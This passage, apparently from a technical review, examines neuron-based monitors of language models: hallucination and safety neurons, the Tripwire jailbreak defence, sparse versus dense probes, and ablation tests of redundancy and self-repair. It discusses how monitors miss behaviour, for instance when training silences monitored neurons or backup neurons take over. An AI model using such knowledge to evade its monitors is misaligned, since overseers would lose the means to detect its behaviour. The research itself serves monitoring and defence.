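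Entropy neurons can affect the end-of-thinking token, as they can any token the model favours, without indicating that the model has solved the problem. They might still be good indicators of something else, such as uncertainty, so it only makes sense to call a neuron diagnostic of a particular state.

Neurons can predict hallucinations without causing them. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) selected hallucination neurons separately for six subject areas. The neurons predicted hallucinations within the same area with an average AUROC of 0.783. They then set these neurons to zero in three models and tested 200 new questions per area. The share of wrong answers rose by 0.19 percentage points, which is well within chance. Tripling the activations changed it by even less.

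Scaling random neurons in the same experiment had almost no effect either. Small random sets can also be poor detectors. In *H-Neurons*, a classifier using a handful of random neurons from Llama 3.1 8B was right 50.6% to 56.1% of the time, depending on the questions.

### When a monitor needs a cause

A monitor that flags an answer, refuses a request or ends the reasoning from outside can use neurons that predict a behaviour without causing it. NEAT's program adds the end-of-thinking token itself, so its exits would work just as well with neurons that only accompany the end of reasoning. The neurons must cause the behaviour if the monitor acts by changing them, for instance by suppressing hallucination neurons to try to reduce wrong answers.

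Causal neurons may also be better for an ordinary detector. A correlation may hold only on the texts used for calibration, whereas the model's weights fix what a neuron adds to the residual stream per unit of activation, so an exit neuron pushes towards stopping in the same way on algebra and chemistry, at least through the direct route.

A monitor has to infer from a neuron's activation whether the behaviour is occurring, and this inference can be wrong even if the neuron has a fixed effect on the output. If the neuron adds 2 to a token's logit while others subtract 5, it is strongly active but the behaviour doesn't occur. The behaviour can also occur while the neuron is inactive, if other neurons raise the logit instead. Both errors remain possible even when the neuron has a causal effect on the calibration problems.

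The argument is more convincing when someone trains the model against the monitor. Training could silence a purely correlated neuron without changing the behaviour. Silencing a causal neuron would at least remove its contribution to the behaviour, though training could make other neurons replace that contribution.

### A test with safety neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide data for a direct comparison in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*. They took instruction-following versions of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B and trained a copy of each to avoid harmful answers. They then ran each original and its copy on the same text and ranked neurons by how much their activations differed between the two, measured as the root mean square difference over all generated tokens. They called the top 20,000 neurons in each model, 2.9% to 5.7% of the total, "safety neurons".

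To test these neurons' effect, the researchers copied their activations from the safer version into the other at every token. They scored the responses with a separate model that gives lower scores to safer text. On a set of harmful questions called BeaverTails, Llama 2's average score fell from −2.4 to −12.0, close to the safer version's −11.8. Copying the activations of 20,000 random neurons from the same layers had no such effect.

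They then used safety neurons as detectors. A logistic regression read their activations at the last token of the prompt and predicted whether the response would be harmful. The researchers trained it on BeaverTails and tested it on four other benchmarks. These are its accuracies for Llama 2, with random neurons again drawn from the same layers:

| Neurons read | JailbreakLLMs | HarmBench | HH-Harmless | RedTeam | Average |
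|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 safety neurons | 78.2% | 76.0% | 77.8% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| 150 random neurons | 74.4% | 69.2% | 78.0% | 78.6% | 75.0% |
| 1,500 safety neurons | 80.5% | 72.5% | 82.8% | 81.6% | 79.4% |
| 1,500 random neurons | 80.8% | 69.1% | 83.4% | 82.2% | 78.8% |
| None, always the commoner label | 54.6% | 62.0% | 63.6% | 65.8% | 61.5% |

If causal neurons were harder to separate from the behaviour, detectors using them should have done better on unfamiliar prompts than detectors using random neurons. With 1,500 neurons, the safety neurons led by only 0.6 points on average. This lead came entirely from HarmBench, and the random neurons did slightly better on the other three benchmarks. With 150 neurons, the safety neurons led by 2.8 points, so selecting neurons helped when the detector could use only a few.

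JailbreakLLMs consists of prompts that people wrote to get round safety training, so it is a fairly demanding test of the argument. The experiments did not include attacks designed to fool the detector itself, which would be harder still. The evidence so far gives little reason to prefer causal neurons when a detector can read more than a thousand neurons.

Chen and colleagues also used such a detector as a safeguard that refuses a request before the model answers. Responses to the requests it allowed were safer on average, including for models that already had safety training. This average doesn't show how many harmless requests the safeguard refused.

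### Tripwire

In *Tripwire*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) combine a detector with an intervention on the same neurons. They count the gate reading and the input reading of each hidden unit as two neurons, so their "neurons" are computed one step before the activations that other monitors use. They record these values at the last token of 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary instructions and 200 exam questions.

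The selection starts with neurons whose average is higher on harmful requests than on ordinary ones. For each of these, a Welch t-test compares the difference with its expected random variation:

$$t = \frac{\bar a_{\text{harm}} - \bar a_{\text{ord}}}{\sqrt{\left(d_{\text{harm}}^2 + d_{\text{ord}}^2\right)/200}}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the neuron's average on harmful requests or ordinary instructions, $d$ is the standard deviation, and 200 is the number of prompts in each set. Testing about a million neurons would produce many false positives, so the researchers use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits false positives to an expected 5% or less of the neurons that pass.

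A further filter removes neurons that also respond to exam questions. It calculates

$$\rho = \frac{\bar a_{\text{exam}} - \bar a_{\text{ord}}}{\bar a_{\text{harm}} - \bar a_{\text{ord}}}$$

where $\bar a_{\text{exam}}$ is the average on exam questions, and rejects neurons above 0.5. A neuron that averages 1 on ordinary instructions, 5 on harmful requests and 2 on exam questions has a $\rho$ of 0.25 and passes. If it averaged 4 on exam questions, $\rho$ would be 0.75 and it would fail. Finally, the remaining neurons are ranked by AUROC, and the top 1,000 or 2,500 form the selection.

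The title calls these neurons "statistically certified", but the 5% limit applies only to false positives, meaning neurons with no real difference between the two sets of prompts. Harmful requests and ordinary instructions also differ in topic and wording, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that almost every neuron shows a statistical difference. With 200 prompts in each set, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations gives $t = 3$, although such a neuron has an AUROC of only about 0.58. Most of the selection therefore comes from the exam-question filter and the ranking, and none of the steps measures a causal effect.

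The intervention holds each selected neuron at its average value for harmful requests, to try to trigger the refusals the model learned in safety training. In one version, the intervention runs only if a logistic regression on the same neurons first classifies the request as harmful. The other version edits the weights so that the intervention is always on.

They tested both versions against four automated methods for writing jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The table gives results for the larger selection, which has 5,000 neurons for the 32-billion-parameter model and 2,500 for the others:

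| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | With detector | Always on | Harmless requests refused, with detector | Always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43.0% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 3.1% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.1% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 3.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 3.8% | 17.5% |

Zhao and colleagues give no separate accuracy for the detector, but the table allows a rough estimate. The attack success rate is at most half a point higher with the detector than with the always-on version, so the detector seems to miss few attacks that the intervention would have stopped. It also prevents most of the wrong refusals. For Llama 3.1 8B, the quality of ordinary answers, which another model graded out of 10, fell from 6.60 to 6.48 with the detector and to 4.84 without it.

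With such a detector, the program could return a standard refusal, as the safeguard built on safety neurons does. Only the always-on version depends on the neurons having a causal effect. They do have one, but it is limited. When the neurons were held at their "harmful" values, Llama 3.1 8B still answered more than two thirds of harmless requests.

It also isn't clear that the effect is specific to these neurons. The paper's ablation compares Tripwire's selection with neurons that have large weights in a trained probe, but not with random neurons. The sets also differ in size: on Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest probe-based set has 10,811 neurons and led to 50% wrong refusals, compared with 31.3% for Tripwire's 2,500. On Llama 2, where the sizes are closer (3,589 and 2,503), the probe-based set let through more attacks (3.3% against 0.8%) but wrongly refused fewer requests (8.8% against 15.0%).

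### Hallucination neurons

*H-Neurons*, the original work on hallucination neurons, selects neurons mainly by whether the model answered correctly. Gao, Chen and colleagues asked six open models trivia questions and sampled ten answers to each. For each model they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without admitting ignorance. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that contained the actual answer, which let the researchers treat filler such as "The answer is" separately.

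For every neuron $k$ and token $t$ they calculated a contribution score called CETT:

$$\mathrm{CETT}_{k,t} = \frac{\lVert c_{k,t}\,v_k\rVert_2}{\lVert m_t\rVert_2}$$

This score is the length of the vector the neuron adds, divided by the length of the layer's whole MLP output. If the activation is −4 and the neuron's output vector has length 0.5, the neuron adds a vector of length 2. If the MLP output has length 20, the score is 0.1. An activation of 4 would give the same score.

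Gao and colleagues describe CETT as a measure of causal efficacy, but it is better understood as a description of how active a neuron is, which is enough for a detector. CETT ignores the direction of the neuron's effect and isn't tied to any token, so a neuron that promotes the wrong answer and one that opposes it can have the same score. In the comparison by Shilov and colleagues, a similar score, activation times the length of the output vector, did no better than shuffled groups.

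Later papers define the score differently. Vaddi and Vaddi keep the sign of the activation and don't divide by the MLP output, so their hallucination neurons may not be the ones the original method would select.

The next step is to average each neuron's score over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens of each response. A logistic regression with weights $\theta$ learns to recognise the answer tokens of wrong answers by minimising

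$$-\sum_i \left[y_i \log \sigma(\theta^\top x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\left(1-\sigma(\theta^\top x_i)\right)\right] + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert_1$$

Here $x_i$ contains the averaged scores, $y_i$ is the label, and $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability. The label is 1 for the answer tokens of wrong answers and 0 for the answer tokens of correct answers and all other tokens. This discourages the classifier from choosing neurons that respond to factual answers in general. (The printed formula for the labels swaps right and wrong answers, but the text makes the intended labels clear.) The last term penalises every nonzero weight, so most weights become exactly zero. Neurons with positive weights are the hallucination neurons.

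The choice of $\lambda$ adds a causal criterion. Gao and colleagues choose the value that maximises the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's trivia score with the selected neurons suppressed. This favours neurons that the model can do without when answering trivia questions.

The selected neurons make up between 0.01 and 0.35 of every thousand neurons, with about 35 selected in Gemma 3 4B. The researchers tested the classifiers on single answers to new trivia questions, where half the answers were wrong, and on questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. The control classifiers used the same number of random neurons.

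| Model | Trivia, random neurons | Trivia, hallucination neurons | Invented things, random neurons | Invented things, hallucination neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% | 91.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 61.1% | 81.0% | 57.4% | 86.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.0% | 76.9% | 56.9% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2% | 83.6% | 58.2% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1% | 70.1% | 50.6% | 43.1% |
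| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.4% | 82.7% | 69.6% | 96.7% |

On trivia, selecting neurons improved accuracy by 14 to 20 points. Results varied more on questions about invented things, and for Llama 3.1 8B the selected neurons did worse than random ones. The classifiers also worked on earlier versions of the models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so these neurons already carried information about wrong answers. The method is harder to use as a runtime monitor because it needs a finished answer and a second model to locate the answer tokens.

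To test for a causal effect, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often the models accepted false premises, followed misleading context, gave up a correct answer when challenged, or obeyed harmful instructions. The rates of these behaviours generally rose with the factor, by about 3 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones. The trend wasn't always steady. Gemma 3 4B, for example, gave in to challenges more often at first and then less often.

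The researchers conclude from this that the neurons drive a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one form of it. The scaling experiments don't establish this. The researchers describe no control with random neurons, and tripling the activity of any set of neurons might make a model more compliant. The four tests also don't measure the wrong answers to factual questions that the neurons were selected to predict.

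Experiments that do measure wrong answers have found little or no benefit from suppressing these neurons. Vaddi and Vaddi found no significant change, and accuracy fell slightly in the re-examination by Cavus and colleagues. Vankadaru and colleagues tried to steer four models on four sets of medical questions, using either the neurons with the highest contribution scores or directions that separate right from wrong answers. Steering the neurons didn't work meaningfully better than steering random ones. The evidence so far supports using hallucination neurons as detectors more than using them to prevent errors. Even the detectors often fail in new subject areas, where Vaddi and Vaddi report that the average AUROC fell from 0.783 to 0.563.

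### Agreement between solutions

Monitors can also use patterns of active neurons without anyone choosing in advance which neurons matter. By 2018, researchers were building monitors that flagged an input to a neural-network classifier when it produced an unfamiliar pattern of active neurons. This method requires examples of normal activity, but not an explanation of what any neuron does.

Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one behind safety neurons) apply a related idea to reasoning models in their work on neuron agreement, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They sample 64 solutions to the same problem and pick one by comparing the neurons that were active in each.

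For every token the model writes, they estimate how much each neuron contributed directly to that token's logit. Roughly the 500 neurons with the largest contributions count as active, and a solution's set contains every neuron that was active at least once. The similarity of two solutions is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. If two solutions have four active neurons each and share three, the similarity is 3/5.

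One selection rule picks the solution most similar to its nearest neighbours. Another picks the solution with the fewest active neurons. The table compares the accuracy of these rules with the average accuracy of the 64 solutions and with the accuracy of a majority vote on the final answer. AIME refers to the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 competitions combined.

| Model | Benchmark | Average solution | Majority vote | Nearest neighbours | Fewest neurons |
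|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | AIME | 74.6% | 86.7% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | GPQA | 66.3% | 68.2% | 68.7% | 66.7% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | AIME | 70.6% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 75.0% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | GPQA | 58.1% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | AIME | 51.7% | 66.7% | 55.0% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GPQA | 59.2% | 61.1% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

Both rules beat the average solution in every row, so the active neurons carry information about correctness. But the rules rarely add anything to a majority vote, which doesn't require access to the model's internals. Results are mixed for programming, where the method could be more useful because two correct programs can look completely different and voting doesn't work. On the benchmark LiveCodeBench, the nearest-neighbour rule scored 61.7% with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, against 61.9% for the average solution, and picking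 the solution with the fewest active neurons scored 58.1%. On some programming tests, picking the solution with the *most* active neurons worked better. A higher count can therefore predict a correct solution on one task and an incorrect one on another, even though every neuron counted made a large estimated contribution to some token.

The rules can also choose a solution after only 32 tokens, so that the model finishes just that one. With Qwen3-4B-Thinking on AIME, this cut the total number of tokens from 55.2 million to 1.2 or 1.3 million, and accuracy was between 80.0% and 81.7%. Chen and colleagues report a saving of about 98%, measured against writing all 64 solutions in full. A single ordinary solution to each problem would take about 0.86 million tokens and be right 74.6% of the time on average. Against this fairer baseline, early selection solves three or four more of the 60 problems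 and uses about 40% to 50% more tokens. With R1-Qwen3-8B on GPQA, three of the four early selection rules did worse than an average solution.

The number of active neurons also rises as the model's next-token predictions become more uncertain, so the output probabilities may provide some of the same information.

### Sparse sets and dense probes

A monitor that needs only detection could use a dense probe, which reads every neuron in a layer or the whole residual stream. Vankadaru and colleagues compared both options on the same activations. For each model they chose the layer that gave the best detection and read its neurons at the last token of a medical question, before the model began to answer. These are the AUROCs for predicting a wrong answer:

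| Model | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 |

The sparse sets did better than the whole layer, but at this size carefully selected neurons did almost no better than random ones. Selected neurons had a clear advantage only in sets of fewer than about 50, and the random sets had caught up by 300. Accuracy peaked at around 300 to 750 neurons and then declined, probably because a probe with more than ten thousand weights fits accidental patterns in its training examples. Stronger regularisation might close the gap between the whole layer and the sparse sets, so the table doesn't show that dense probes are inherently worse.

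This also helps to explain why random neurons did so badly in *H-Neurons*. Those sets were much smaller, and they didn't come from one layer already known to be informative. The set for Llama 3.1 8B had only about nine neurons, and careful selection matters a great deal when there are so few.

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, compared neurons with the residual stream instead. They used 8,000 factual prompts to rank neurons from all layers of three models by how differently each neuron behaved before right and wrong answers. They then trained new probes on those neurons for two other sets of questions. When probes on neurons and probes on the residual stream had the same number of inputs, roughly 4,000, they did about equally well. Large sets of random neurons were again competitive, and selecting neurons helped mainly when the set was very small.

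Storage is a better reason than computing time to prefer a sparse set. Recording all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B at two bytes each takes about 2.8 gigabytes for a 3,000-token response, whereas recording 500 neurons takes 3 megabytes. An organisation could routinely store the smaller set for later investigation. A sparse set saves little computing time because the model computes all its activations anyway, and a probe on one layer adds about 14,000 multiplications per token to the billions that the model already performs.

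Sparse sets are also easier to inspect. An auditor can examine nine neurons one by one, reading the texts that activate each, checking which tokens its output vector promotes, and ablating it. The auditor can also remove a dense probe's direction from the activations and measure the effect, but none of the probe's thousands of small weights is an obvious one to examine first. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes this trade-off between accuracy and ease of inspection for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A probe on sparse autoencoder features was less accurate than one on the residual stream, but it put nearly all its weight on a few features, while the residual-stream probe had no weights that stood out.

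An auditor who has checked nine neurons knows what the monitor reads, but not what else in the model carries the same information. Most of the hallucination neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected had close substitutes outside the selection, and a few hundred random neurons can detect wrong answers about as well as chosen ones. If someone retrains the model and the nine neurons stop activating, the auditor can't conclude that the model has stopped hallucinating.

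## Whether a neuron is necessary, sufficient or replaceable

If other neurons can replace the ones a monitor reads, the behaviour can continue while the monitor's neurons are inactive. Researchers look for replacements by removing neurons one at a time and in combination, and checking whether the model still makes the same prediction. Shilov and colleagues did this for thousands of groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They found the groups automatically, without deciding in advance which behaviours to look for.

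### Finding groups

They started with ten million prompts, half from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical text, then added about half a million covering code, quizzes and other languages. At the last token of each prompt, they scored every neuron by its activation times its gradient and kept the top five in each layer.

Two neurons may often reach the top five together because they have related functions, or only because each of them gets there often. If one neuron is in the top five on 1% of ten million prompts and another on 2%, they would share 2,000 prompts by chance. Shilov and colleagues linked two neurons only if the number of prompts they shared was at least eight standard deviations above chance, which in this example is about 2,350. The Leiden algorithm, a standard method, then divided the network of links into communities, meaning sets of neurons with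 unusually strong links to each other. Shilov and colleagues ran it at six values of the setting that controls community size, pooled the results and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

Seventeen neurons were in the top five of their layer on more than 20% of prompts. Shilov and colleagues call them "always on" and exclude them from every community. A neuron that affects so many different predictions is unlikely to be specific to any one behaviour, so it would probably make a poor monitor.

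### Three ablation tests

The tests set neurons to zero at the last token and measure the KL divergence between the original next-token distribution $p_x$ and the new one. For a prompt $x$, a community $C$ and a set of layers $S$, they are

$$\mathrm{Nec} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_x \,\Vert\, p_x^{-C_S}\right), \quad \mathrm{Suff} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_x \,\Vert\, p_x^{C|S}\right), \quad \mathrm{LayerNec} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_x \,\Vert\, p_x^{-S}\right)$$

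where $C_S$ is the part of the community that lies in those layers.

| Test | Neurons removed from the chosen layers | Required KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Group necessity | The community | at least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | at most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | at least 0.7 |

If the model was originally certain of one token, the KL divergence is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is that token's probability after the ablation. A divergence of 0.2 then means the probability has fallen to about 82%, and 0.7 means it has fallen to about 50%.

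Layer necessity rules out cases where a community seems sufficient only because its layers contribute nothing to the prediction. In such layers, keeping any group of neurons would preserve the prediction. Group necessity doesn't fully exclude this case, because a community might only cancel the output of other neurons in the same layers. Removing the community alone would then damage the prediction, while removing all the neurons in those layers would not.

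"Sufficient" has a narrow meaning here, because the test leaves the attention heads, the MLPs in all other layers and the always-on neurons working. It shows only that the community preserves a prediction on a text where the model already makes it. Activating the same neurons on another text might not produce the behaviour, so a community that passes the test could still raise false alarms.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht and colleagues identified the 28 addition neurons in layer 18 and applied a similar test using accuracy. When they set every other neuron in the layer to zero, Llama 3.1 8B got 86% of additions right, compared with 95% normally. The failures on larger numbers suggest that they had missed some of the neurons involved.

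### The "an" community

Llama 3.1 8B predicts "essential" with 75% probability after the text "Diagnostic services play an". When Shilov and colleagues removed six neurons, its top prediction became "crucial" (33%), which is ungrammatical after "an".

The community containing these neurons passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". This shows that the community is specific to "an", but not that it matters for most uses of the word. Shilov and colleagues therefore tested the six neurons, in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, on another 8,000 prompts ending in "an", drawn whether or not the community had passed on them. The original top token had an average probability of 0.57.

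| Neurons removed from the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

On most of these prompts, ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers are nearly sufficient. Removing only the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in these layers, perhaps because the remaining neurons promote other words. On a few prompts, removing the six made almost no difference. For instance, the model still predicts "example" after "to give you an" without them.

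Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the community had passed. They removed all the other neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones.

| Members of the community kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
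| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 recovers most of the behaviour by itself, but removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. The neurons in layers 5 and 12 can replace it without the other three. Softmax saturation may partly explain this.

In another community, a single neuron is critical. Its seven neurons, in layers 23 to 27, help the model copy a name from earlier in the text. In a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", they lead it to predict "Delta" where it would otherwise predict "location". Removing one of them, in layer 23, raises the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Both communities pass the same test of group necessity, so the test doesn't show which neurons are needed.

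### Reading and testing redundant neurons

A monitor that reads only the layer 14 neuron could miss the "an" behaviour, because the other five neurons in the group can produce it while that neuron is inactive. Reading all six and flagging any combination that can preserve the prediction would reduce misses but create more ways to raise a false alarm.

A neuron's activity can be good evidence that a feature is present even if the neuron is redundant. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studies a language model whose MLP units carry out explicit logical operations. One unit distinguishes function words such as "the" from content words. The model uses this distinction, but many other units also carry it, so ablating the one unit changed next-token predictions by less than 0.001 on the natural-log scale. The paper concludes that the unit's activity reliably indicates that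 the feature is present. To test the feature's importance, it recommends removing the feature's direction, which removes the feature from all the units at once.

Redundancy also complicates the choice of neurons. Someone who checks a shortlist by ablating one neuron at a time would discard the layer 14 neuron, the strongest of the six. A second check, which keeps one candidate at a time and ablates the others, would reveal the layer 14 neuron's effect. Testing every combination is practical only for small groups. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, but 500, the most that NEAT's consistency filter allows, have about $10^{150}$.

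### Separate groups with the same effect

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of neurons within groups of 12, in four models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. One experiment used questions with an intermediate step, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to the activations they have on the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and the model's answer changed from Scar to Simba.

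Across three models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer on 28 of 32 questions, while doing the same to 12 random neurons never did. Usually a few of the 12 selected neurons were enough. The smallest subset that worked had between one and eight neurons, depending on the model and the question.

On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. A researcher who found just one of these subsets might wrongly conclude that the behaviour was located only there. There may be more alternatives, since Yavuz searched only the 12 selected neurons.

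Alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed on 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, and on 4 of the 13 where it led by more. A smaller lead is easier to reverse, so more subsets can reverse it. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, and there were at most 11 questions per model, so this pattern needs confirmation.

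Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can pass several causal tests and still be useless to a monitor. Qwen3-0.6B chose between two cities in questions about capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%. Zeroing random neurons had no such effect, and the result held on new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other questions about capitals changed nothing. The activations were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The model relies on this constant contribution, which carries no detectable information about the particular question.

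Shilov and colleagues also set neurons to zero in their tests, so a community could pass because its neurons contribute a constant amount. Excluding the always-on neurons makes this less likely. Repeating the tests with each neuron set to its average activation instead of zero would show how many communities depend on activity that changes with the text.

### Compensation by later layers

All six "an" neurons may be active at the same time, so they can be redundant without the rest of the model compensating when one is missing. Later layers can also change their output after an ablation and restore part of the lost effect.

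In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether later layers compensate for a disrupted one in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on a different prompt. When they did this to an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the logit of the most likely token. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, the two changes together made up for about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, so dropout doesn't explain the compensation.

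Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the outputs of single attention heads on ordinary text, and measured compensation as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3. Compensation appeared in many late layers across several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens, sometimes exceeding the head's direct contribution.

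Part of the compensation comes from the final rescaling, because removing a head's output usually reduces the divisor and so raises the remaining logits. By a rough measure, this alone made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Individual neurons also compensate. After Rushing and Nanda removed one head in Llama 7B, the neuron that compensated most restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined. However, the neurons involved change with the text. For one head in the small model Pythia 160M, each neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on at most 16% of tokens. It would therefore be hard to draw up a fixed list of backup neurons for a monitor.

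The linear responses that Ahmad and colleagues measured suggest a simpler explanation for much of this behaviour. Later components normally oppose a signal, so removing the signal also removes their opposition. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in the study, though the experiments tested judgements of true and false statements rather than ordinary text. In each of the four models studied, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict, so compensation doesn't always hide an important neuron.

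Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, also found that layers oppose each other in ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, a layer's output tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they subtracted one layer's output from the next layer's input, some layers, most strongly the early ones, changed the direction of their output and partly restored what was missing. A loss of opposition alone wouldn't explain this restoration, but Patrawala and colleagues caution that such a large change puts the model in a state it doesn't reach in normal use.

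### Searching for hidden backups

Testing components one at a time in the ordinary model misses some backups. A well-studied example is how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Three attention heads copy the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the right name's lead of 2.57 logits by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

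Gong and colleagues prove that a completely inactive backup can have the same activation, gradient and individual ablation effect as an irrelevant component. No score based only on these measurements can separate the two. They therefore measure each candidate $u$ twice, with the primary set $P$ present and with it removed:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(P) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid P\ \text{removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid P\ \text{present})$$

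Here $\mathcal{E}$ is how much the model's output changes when $u$ is ablated. A component scores zero if it is irrelevant or matters equally in both cases, while a backup scores above zero. Ranking components by this score identified the eight known backup heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score that used only the ordinary model.

Gong and colleagues tested heads rather than neurons, but the same comparison could help to evaluate NEAT. A researcher could remove the exit neurons at the step where the model stops reasoning, then look for other neurons whose removal now lowers the end-of-thinking token's probability more than it did when the exit neurons were intact. If the model still stops on time without its exit neurons, this search would help to show whether backup neurons took over or the exit neurons never mattered.

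Not every such search finds a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how models represent the difference between living and non-living things. Repeating the search after removing the identified circuit revealed no strong, compact replacement. The paper notes that a backup could still be spread over many more connections, or appear only with different data or a different measure.

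### How many predictions have such a group

Shilov and colleagues tested their communities on about 8.9 million prompts that they hadn't used for discovery. Some community passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of these prompts. The share fell to 8.7% when the same community had to pass across at least four layers together, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. With communities limited to 16 neurons, the single-layer share was 6.7%.

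The explanations counted in these figures are partial, because a community accounts only for what the tested layers contribute to the prediction. The pass rate of about 3% for shuffled groups in the comparison of attribution scores indicates that some passes are also due to chance.

Most of the behaviours are also far simpler than those that monitors are meant to detect. A language model sorted 5,281 communities by function and put 42.3% under common phrases, such as "each other", 19.5% under lowering the probability of particular tokens, and only 3.7% under retrieval or computation. The study used Llama 3.1 8B, which isn't a reasoning model and has no end-of-thinking token, so the results don't show whether exit neurons form a necessary and sufficient group.

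The other 89.7% of prompts may still depend on small groups that the search missed. The discovery data may contain too few examples of a behaviour, or the attribution score may miss some of the neurons that produce it. The algorithm can also separate neurons that work together, because it puts each neuron in only one community at each setting. The search excluded the last two layers, where attributions were spread across more neurons.

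The study also measured and removed neurons only at the final token of each prompt. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 at earlier positions, and attention then carries their results forward. Ablating neurons at the final token does not affect this earlier processing. A reasoning model may decide to stop gradually, over thousands of tokens, so testing whether its exit neurons are necessary would require ablating them throughout the solution.

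## Whether the same neurons would be selected again

Several neurons often carry the same information, so repeating a selection on new prompts may produce a different list of neurons that works just as well. This is especially likely with hallucination neurons, because researchers select them with a sparse classifier.

### Why a sparse classifier keeps one of two similar neurons

Training a sparse classifier minimises its prediction error plus an L1 penalty, which is based on the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose neurons A and B have identical activations on every calibration prompt, and good predictions need a combined weight of 2. Every way of dividing this weight between them gives the same predictions and the same L1 penalty. An L2 penalty, which uses the squares of the weights, is lowest when the two weights are equal.

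| Weight of A | Weight of B | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

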